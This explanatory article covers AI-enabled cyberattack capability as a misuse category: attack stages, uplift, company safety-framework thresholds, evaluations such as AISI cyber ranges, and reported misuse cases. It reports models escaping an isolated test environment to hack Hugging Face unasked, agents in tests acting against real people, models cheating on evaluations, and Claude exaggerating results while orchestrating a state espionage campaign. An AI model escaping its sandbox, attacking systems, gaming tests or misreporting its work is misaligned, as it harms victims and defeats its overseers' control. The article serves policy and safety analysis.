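# AI-enabled cyberattack capability as a misuse category in government policy and frontier safety frameworks

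## What AI help with hacking means and how a framework regulates it

AI-enabled cyberattack capability is an AI model's ability to break into computer systems or help someone else do so. Governments and AI companies treat it as one of a few dangerous capabilities of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. They usually list it next to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies regulate it through safety frameworks, documents that state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The European Union and three American states have added legal duties.

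In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to take actions instead of only answering questions. Four of the five succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

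### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, because a defender who blocks one step can stop the whole attack. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven steps, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", meaning the theft or sabotage the attacker intended. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) sorts examples of AI misuse along that chain, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. Four steps are enough to understand the rules: finding a way in, exploiting it, moving through the network and causing the damage.

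An attacker learns what software the target runs and who works there, then looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. A careless employee can be as useful to the attacker as a software flaw. The misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues collected at this stage is fairly ordinary. People looked up published vulnerabilities, researched a target's infrastructure and read about its staff. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers have also asked models to map out finance and personnel departments, which makes it easier to send a convincing email to the right person.

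The next step requires an exploit, which is code or a method that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Exploits for a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, are especially dangerous because no patch exists. In May 2026 Google's analysts reported the first zero-day exploit that they believe criminals developed with AI. The exploit, a Python script, let an attacker who already had a valid login bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The tool's developer had introduced a logic error by hard-coding an assumption about whom to trust. Standard scanners look for crashes and tend to miss such errors, whereas a language model can compare what the code does with what its developer evidently intended. The evidence that AI was involved is stylistic (tutorial-like comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score), so it is hard to tell how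 much the model contributed to the discovery.

The first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds what the intruder wants. Moving through the network, called lateral movement, involves stealing passwords, gaining administrator rights and accessing other machines. Moving quickly gives defenders less time to notice. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), Microsoft linked an AI tool named CyberStrikeAI to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted web shells, small programs that accept remote commands, on three servers within 13 minutes.

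A cyberattack can end in sabotage, extortion or theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Anthropic's model, Claude, at every stage, including extracting and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took more than 300,000 identity records from one North African government authority.

Attackers use models more at some stages of the attack chain than at others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had sought help with building tools, mostly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used the model for lateral movement. Those 54 scored higher than average on Anthropic's risk scale (56.4 against 46.8 out of 100), but part of the gap may come from the scale itself,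 because one component measures how much the model contributed. In the second half of the period, tool-building fell by 12%, while listing a network's accounts, which an intruder does after getting in, rose by 8.9%. These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, which may differ from those it missed.

### Advice, automation and autonomous attack

AI help with hacking can take three forms: advice, automation and autonomous attack. In advice, the model explains, plans or writes code, and a person carries out the attack. In automation, a person chooses the target and directs the operation while the model executes the steps. In an autonomous attack, no person directs the operation. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives a finer scale of six levels, modelled on the levels of driving automation. On that scale, a tool that runs whole attack sequences in well-defined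 scenarios counts as only semi-automated.

The standard example of automation is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let it run them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decision points. Guru and colleagues later counted 30 attack techniques in the campaign, but dozens of medium-risk accounts in their data used a similar number. The campaign stood out because the attackers set up the model to chain those techniques together and choose its next step based on what it found.

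A year later, this arrangement had spread. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that in most of the operations it described, the model executed or orchestrated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The company picked its most notable cases, so the proportion is weak evidence about everyday misuse. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. No one had to approve each round, but people had designed the loop and chosen the victims, so the case still counts as automation.

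In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that no one had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a real attack from end to end. That changed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the AI got from a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet on its own, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The incident does not fit neatly under "misuse", because no user had asked for the attack, so a safeguard that looks for malicious customers would not have caught it.

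An attacker who gets only advice from an AI must still do the work, so they remain limited by their skill and time. Automation removes much of that work, so one person can pursue many victims. An autonomous system could run continuously against many targets without needing a person's attention, which is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, regards full automation as a leap that calls for additional safeguards.

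Company rules nevertheless tend to combine the three. Amazon's threshold covers a model that gives a moderately skilled person enough help to discover valuable new vulnerabilities "and automate the development and exploitation" of them, so it includes both advice and automation. The Forum's summary of industry practice is also inconsistent. One passage lists two core dangers, help for non-experts and attacks "without human intervention", but another widens the second to automating "portions or the entirety" of an attack. Under the narrower wording, the Chinese campaign of 2025 would fall outside the second danger, and it might fall outside the first as well, because a state-sponsored group is hardly a non-expert.

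### One vulnerability, two finders

Most of these abilities are dual use, meaning they have both harmful and legitimate uses. A flaw in SQLite, a database engine popular among developers, shows why. Attackers knew of the flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2025-6965, before SQLite's makers did. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the company had intelligence that someone was about to exploit a vulnerability, and its AI agent Big Sleep then found this one, which let Google head off the attack. Google has not said whether the attackers had used AI themselves. Knowing where the error was in the code was useful both for breaking in and for fixing it, and an attacker or a defender could have asked a model to find it in the same words.

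An attacker who finds a flaw can use it at once, but a defender has to write a patch and then wait for everyone who runs the software to install it, which takes weeks to months, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The same article explains that this delay was once tolerable because writing a working exploit took scarce expertise, so attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered vulnerabilities. A model that writes exploits in hours removes that limit on attackers.

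A developer therefore cannot just make its models refuse every question about hacking, because that would also deny help to the people who patch software. Some requests are less ambiguous, since few defenders need working ransomware or a program for copying out a victim's data in bulk. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic makes roughly this distinction, blocking such requests on its most capable models and sending riskier dual-use requests through a programme that checks who is asking. Such vetted access, which gives checked users abilities that stay blocked for everyone else, is now a large part of how companies handle hacking requests.

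### Uplift and marginal risk

Frameworks use the concept of uplift to assess AI help with hacking. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools available without it. A model that can explain a well-known attack may provide little uplift, because a search engine may do the job as well. The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers give one group the model and another group only existing resources such as search engines, set both the same task and compare the results. For example, if 20 of 100 novices broke into a practice machine without the model and 50 of 100 with it, the uplift would be 30 percentage points.

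Marginal risk applies the same comparison to harm instead of performance. It is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it does not, with all other available tools present in both cases. Amazon's threshold includes this comparison by requiring that the help go "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attackers work faster and on a larger scale. A trial with novices on a single task measures capability uplift, but it would miss a competent criminal who robs 200 companies in the time that ten used to take. Yet the early evidence pointed to throughput. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected in 2025 that AI would mostly increase the volume and impact of familiar attacks up to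 2027. It also expected only highly capable states to exploit AI fully in advanced operations in the near term. This second forecast now looks less accurate, as the multi-victim campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report include one by a hacktivist using stolen access keys and several by criminals seeking money. One of the criminal campaigns extracted data belonging to roughly 200 organisations through a single software supplier.

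The harder problem with marginal risk is that the baseline rises as companies release more capable models. Once one company has released a capable model, a second company with a similar model can correctly argue that its own release adds little risk. If every developer reasons this way, the total danger keeps growing even though each release seems to add little. Open-weight models raise the baseline permanently, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and nobody can recall the copies. Still, a framework that ignored the baseline would restrict capabilities that every attacker can already get, and those restrictions would hurt defenders.

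The concept also fits advice better than autonomous attacks. With advice, one can compare a person with and without the model. In an autonomous attack there is no assisted person, so the comparison has to be between an attack and no attack.

### From risk category to release decision

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks use different terms but follow roughly the same order.

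The company first turns a risk category, in this case cyber, into threat scenarios. A proper scenario specifies the attacker, the vulnerability, the techniques and the damage. Scenarios can draw on past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread from Ukraine through companies worldwide in 2017. The company then looks for the bottleneck, the step that has held attackers back and where a model would help them most. Discovering a zero-day is an obvious candidate, because it can take an expert months.

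The company uses the scenarios to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Microsoft has four levels. A "low" model can gather public information about threats but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack. A "medium" model partly automates separate tasks for a low-skilled attacker, such as identifying targets. A "high" model gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in creating highly destructive attacks, for instance by discovering zero-day exploits. A "critical" model either gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-funded expert group to use novel strategies against hardened targets, which are systems with serious, up-to-date protection.

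That mention of experts is unusual, because most company thresholds concern unskilled attackers. The Forum concedes that they generally leave out the highly skilled groups that could do the greatest harm. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the risk score, which gives some reason to doubt that thresholds should be based on skill. Nearly every company also treats zero-day discovery as a major marker, although Anthropic's investigators now see a more pronounced risk in what models do across the whole attack chain.

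A framework can also use other kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a weak indicator of hacking ability. A risk threshold limits the probability or size of the harm itself, which no one can estimate reliably. An outcome threshold applies to models that could cause a specified event, such as the complete takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

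Developers then test the model for evidence of whether it has reached the threshold. They often test it before adding any safeguards, to see the most it can do, then again with safeguards in place and once more close to release. No single result is conclusive, and the Forum acknowledges that the field does not yet know which combination of results would be. The thresholds also use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which are open to interpretation, so the company that built the model ultimately has to judge whether it has reached the threshold.

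If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards to reduce misuse. It can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitor accounts and restrict who gets which abilities. Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but not its underlying ability, so further training can undo the refusals. Anyone with the model weights can do this and can also run the model without the developer's other safeguards. Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk allows a general release, a release to selected users or no release, and whether outsiders may have the weights.

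### How cyber entered the frameworks, and who can enforce them

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a draft that tracked cybersecurity as one of four risk categories, weeks after a US executive order listed offensive hacking as an ability of concern. Google's first framework, published in May 2024, defined a cyber capability level as the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, as quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories could choose which risks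 to cover, so the inclusion of cyber in nearly all the frameworks was the companies' own decision.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so no one outside a company can enforce a framework that rests on them alone, and the company can rewrite it. A code of practice is closer to law. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act. A statute binds every developer that meets its definition, and a public authority can take violators to court. The three can also overlap. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the state's attorney general may be able to enforce a threshold that a company set for itself.

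## How testers judge whether a model can carry out cyberattacks

The decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends mostly on tests. The simplest are quizzes on subjects such as network protocols and malware. They show what a model knows, but a model can explain an attack correctly and still fail to carry it out. Testers therefore prefer practical tasks, from short puzzles to attempts to attack real software, and compare the results with records of what attackers have done with AI. More realistic evidence is usually harder to reproduce, which makes it harder to compare models.

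Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No British AI statute requires developers to submit their models for testing, so AISI depends on their cooperation.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Each challenge tests a particular skill, such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or does not.

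GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own set of challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Models have since been tested on harder sets. AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later AISI comparison, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. That gap is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own scores in the two reports, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable.

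Scores also depend on how testers count attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. AISI averages the success rate of single attempts. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on every attempt would score 20% by AISI's method and 93% by OpenAI's (1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93). OpenAI's score is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and AISI's when the attacker may get only one chance.

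AISI also uses its narrow tasks to measure how quickly models improve. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The task times are rough because AISI timed experts on only some tasks and used estimates for the rest.

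Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat this trend, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped the amount of text it could process. Testers call this saturation, which happens when models solve nearly everything in a test, so a more capable model can no longer score noticeably higher.

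Scores can also be too high. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so a model may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. Some models look for answers during the test, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes. The presence of a flag also implies that there is a way to reach it, which is information a real attacker lacks.

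### Exploit-writing benchmarks

Exploit-writing benchmarks test whether a model can write a working exploit for a real vulnerability. One of the largest, CyberGym, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model reads a description of each one and has to make the vulnerable program crash. The crash counts only if the patched version does not also crash, because a crash in both would suggest that the model had triggered a different bug.

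Crashing a program is much easier than controlling it, so ExploitBench scores models on a ladder of 16 abilities. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitGym tests for arbitrary code execution on 898 flaws, but with the standard protections turned off. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow arbitrary code execution, so even a perfect model would score about 65%.

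Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI found that some sceptics had relied on results from an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its unusual skill at writing exploits.

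These benchmarks mostly don't test whether a model can find a flaw, because the model is usually given a description of it. Epoch AI therefore assessed that ability separately. It knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it relied on results from companies that used the model on their own software.

### Simulated networks

A real attack requires many steps across several machines, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. To test whether a model can manage this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out an attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was the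 first model to finish the range.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had previously completed, in three of ten. A result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer that keeps training the model afterward may release a more capable version.

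Both ranges contained a planted route to the target and lacked active defenders. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026). It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. The model started with network access but no login. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section's main administrator account.

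OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, a range that AISI had spent five months building. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for longer.

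AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. A configuration error also made the task easier by letting the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

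Zero Energy also had no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice it. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login details harder to steal, because it did not work well in the simulation.

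Other features may have made the range harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive, no cloud systems and none of the forgotten old software that most companies have, so there were fewer ways in. A larger budget, better tools or human guidance might also improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test provides no direct evidence of uplift.

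More realistic tests can also endanger people outside them. In a comparison of two ranges, AISI ran seven models 122 times. It gave the agents internet access because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Zero Energy had no internet access, which was safer, but the models could not look up documentation or download tools as an intruder would.

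### Tests on real software

The security firm Irregular's FrontierCyber test avoids the problem of artificial targets by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Experts set a goal they can verify, such as changing data without permission, but they do not plant a flaw or know in advance how to reach the goal. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days.

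A model cannot have memorised the solution to an unpublished zero-day, so contamination is much less of a problem here. But Irregular has to withhold the details until the software's makers fix the flaws, so outsiders cannot check the work. Some targets were also easier than they would be in practice. In one browser challenge, Irregular turned off the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

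Companies' experience with their own code is less controlled but covers far more software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations around the time Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw.

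That increase does not prove that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open-weight models recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic presented as examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

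The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But curl may have had few flaws left to find, in which case even a much better model would have done no better.

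Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. Skill at exploiting flaws helps with finding them, because a model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, also found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. A threshold that mentions only the discovery of zero-days could miss improvements in writing exploits and combining bugs.

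### Records of misuse

Records of real attacks are the only direct evidence of what attackers do with AI. The best-documented case is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign of 2025, in which Claude did most of the work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and said the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its output.

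*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". AI did almost all of the work by volume, but this description understates the role of people, because choosing whom to attack takes little time yet determines most of the harm.

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Without them, nobody outside the company could confirm its account. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant. Still, a developer can see the attacker's instructions to the model. Investigators working for the victim usually see only the commands that reached the network, and cannot easily tell whether a person or a model wrote them.

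The 2026 cases rely less on one company's claims, because Google, Microsoft and Switzerland have also reported AI-assisted attacks. Booz Allen mentions another case, in which suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen doesn't name the country or the tools, so this case is much weaker evidence than the others.

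The July intrusion at Hugging Face is evidence of capability but not of misuse. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A model may therefore do real damage without the skills that expert-level puzzles measure.

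The number of attacks has not risen in step with test scores. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin wrote in September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that no one had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Safeguards and restricted access may have kept the best models from criminals, or victims may not have noticed the attacks yet. Attackers may also have lacked something other than technical skill, such as a way to make money from access. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC nevertheless considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, although it expects attackers' goals to stay the same.

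### From threat scenarios to thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) recommends that companies decide which of these results should count towards their thresholds based on the bottleneck in each threat scenario. They should start with the worst plausible outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and money.

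Suppose the scenario is a criminal gang using ransomware to shut down a group of hospitals. The company might assume that the gang can buy the ransomware and a stolen password but cannot get from the first computer it breaks into to the hospitals' central servers. The company would then set its threshold at a model that lets moderately skilled people take over a well-protected network. A quiz, or a benchmark that requires only a single exploit, would be poor evidence of that ability, so the company would need a cyber range or a controlled trial.

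The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies test models for significant uplift in five abilities in particular: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. It also advises companies to revise their scenarios as attackers change their methods.

The method makes a company's reasoning easier to follow, but it does not determine what score is too high. The Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what counts as good security, although several thresholds depend on it. For example, AISI considers Zero Energy a hardened target and says the result supports OpenAI's decision to place the Astra models in its highest risk category, but a critic could reply that a network without a security team is not hardened.

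Companies also use different tests. Only two of the nine benchmarks the Forum lists appear in more than one member's documents. One is Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Mythos Preview has essentially saturated. The other, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary programming.

### Test scores and expected damage

Even a perfect test of hacking ability would not measure expected damage, which also depends on how many people use the model for attacks, whom they target, how often defenders stop them and how much harm each successful attack does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises safety frameworks for relying on capability tests that do not measure risk directly. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that cyber tests do not share a scale and cannot give the probability of a real incident.

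Suppose criminals use a model in 1,000 attacks a year, and it succeeds 90% of the time on a range without defenders. If real security teams stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the criminals break into 180 organisations. If the teams stop 90%, that number falls to 90, even though the model's test score is the same. The marginal risk is the number of break-ins minus those the criminals would have managed without the model.

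Models' ability to avoid detection therefore matters, and it may improve more slowly than their other skills. In Irregular's smaller exercises, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored about the same on evasion (52% against 51%).

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities affect which others, and each quantity's probability changes with new evidence. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model could attack a defended network. They expect a model with that ability to pass a test on an undefended network 90% of the time, and a model without it to pass 40% of the time. If the model passes, the probability rises from 30% to 49% (0.27 ÷ 0.55), so the experts should be more worried but still unsure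 whether the model has the ability.

The method requires experts to state how much they trust each test, so others can challenge their estimates. But these estimates are still largely guesses, and two groups of experts could reach different conclusions from the same result. Tests against active defenders would give them better data, and AISI is adding such defences to its ranges.

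## OpenAI's two cyber thresholds and the release of GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI wrote the current rules for that level in April 2025, when it had no model at that level. They required the company to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Astra is therefore a chance to check whether a company kept a voluntary commitment once keeping it could mean halting development.

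### Why OpenAI tracks cyber

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers three "tracked categories" of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from a frontier model to severe harm.
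- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to enabling that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could avert it once the event had happened.

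This definition of severe harm is very demanding. The 2026 data theft that affected roughly 200 organisations falls far short of it, so cyber qualifies because of possible future attacks rather than past ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names three possible attacks: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Even a loss of a few billion dollars would fall far short of the framework's definition.

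The net-new criterion avoids one problem with marginal risk by using a fixed 2021 baseline. A hacking ability that nobody had in 2021 still counts as new even when every rival's model has it. OpenAI considers rivals' models only later, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### The High threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

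In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. OpenAI's two examples are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably those useful in a real attack. Either is enough, so a model that is excellent at finding and exploiting flaws can be High even if it navigates poorly inside a network.

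Unlike most companies, OpenAI does not mention the attacker's skill here. A model that lets an expert gang rob ten times as many companies would qualify even if novices could do nothing with it. Giving good advice alone probably would not qualify a model, because both examples require automation.

Requiring a model to automate both discovery and exploitation could exclude some dangerous models. Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the two skills can improve separately. A model that could only exploit known flaws could still attack the many organisations that have not installed a published patch. OpenAI could still rate such a model High, because it presents its examples of removing bottlenecks as illustrations, not as a complete list.

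A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard. The company needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely internally. (A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.) OpenAI must also contribute to better cyberdefence policies and tools.

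OpenAI can defend its misuse safeguards by arguing that attackers cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. An appendix suggests evidence for each argument. To test the monitoring, for example, OpenAI could measure how hard it is for hired attackers to create a certain number of accounts without being detected.

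### The Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber if it can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The zero-day condition requires functional exploits, so crashing a program is not enough. The exploits must cover "all severity levels", which presumably means that the model has to exploit the most serious flaws as well as minor ones. The condition also requires many systems, so a single exploit would not meet it. The model may use tools. OpenAI does not say how many systems are required or define "hardened" or "critical".

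The condition that no human intervenes can exclude dangerous models. Suppose a model makes an elite hacking team 50 times more productive but needs a hint from the team every few days. It could be more dangerous than a less skilled model that is fully autonomous, yet on a strict reading it would stay at High. Microsoft's framework covers this case by including expert groups in its top level.

The condition on whole attacks is narrow because it requires a novel strategy. The Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would not have met it, because the campaign relied on ordinary tools and on human decisions at critical points.

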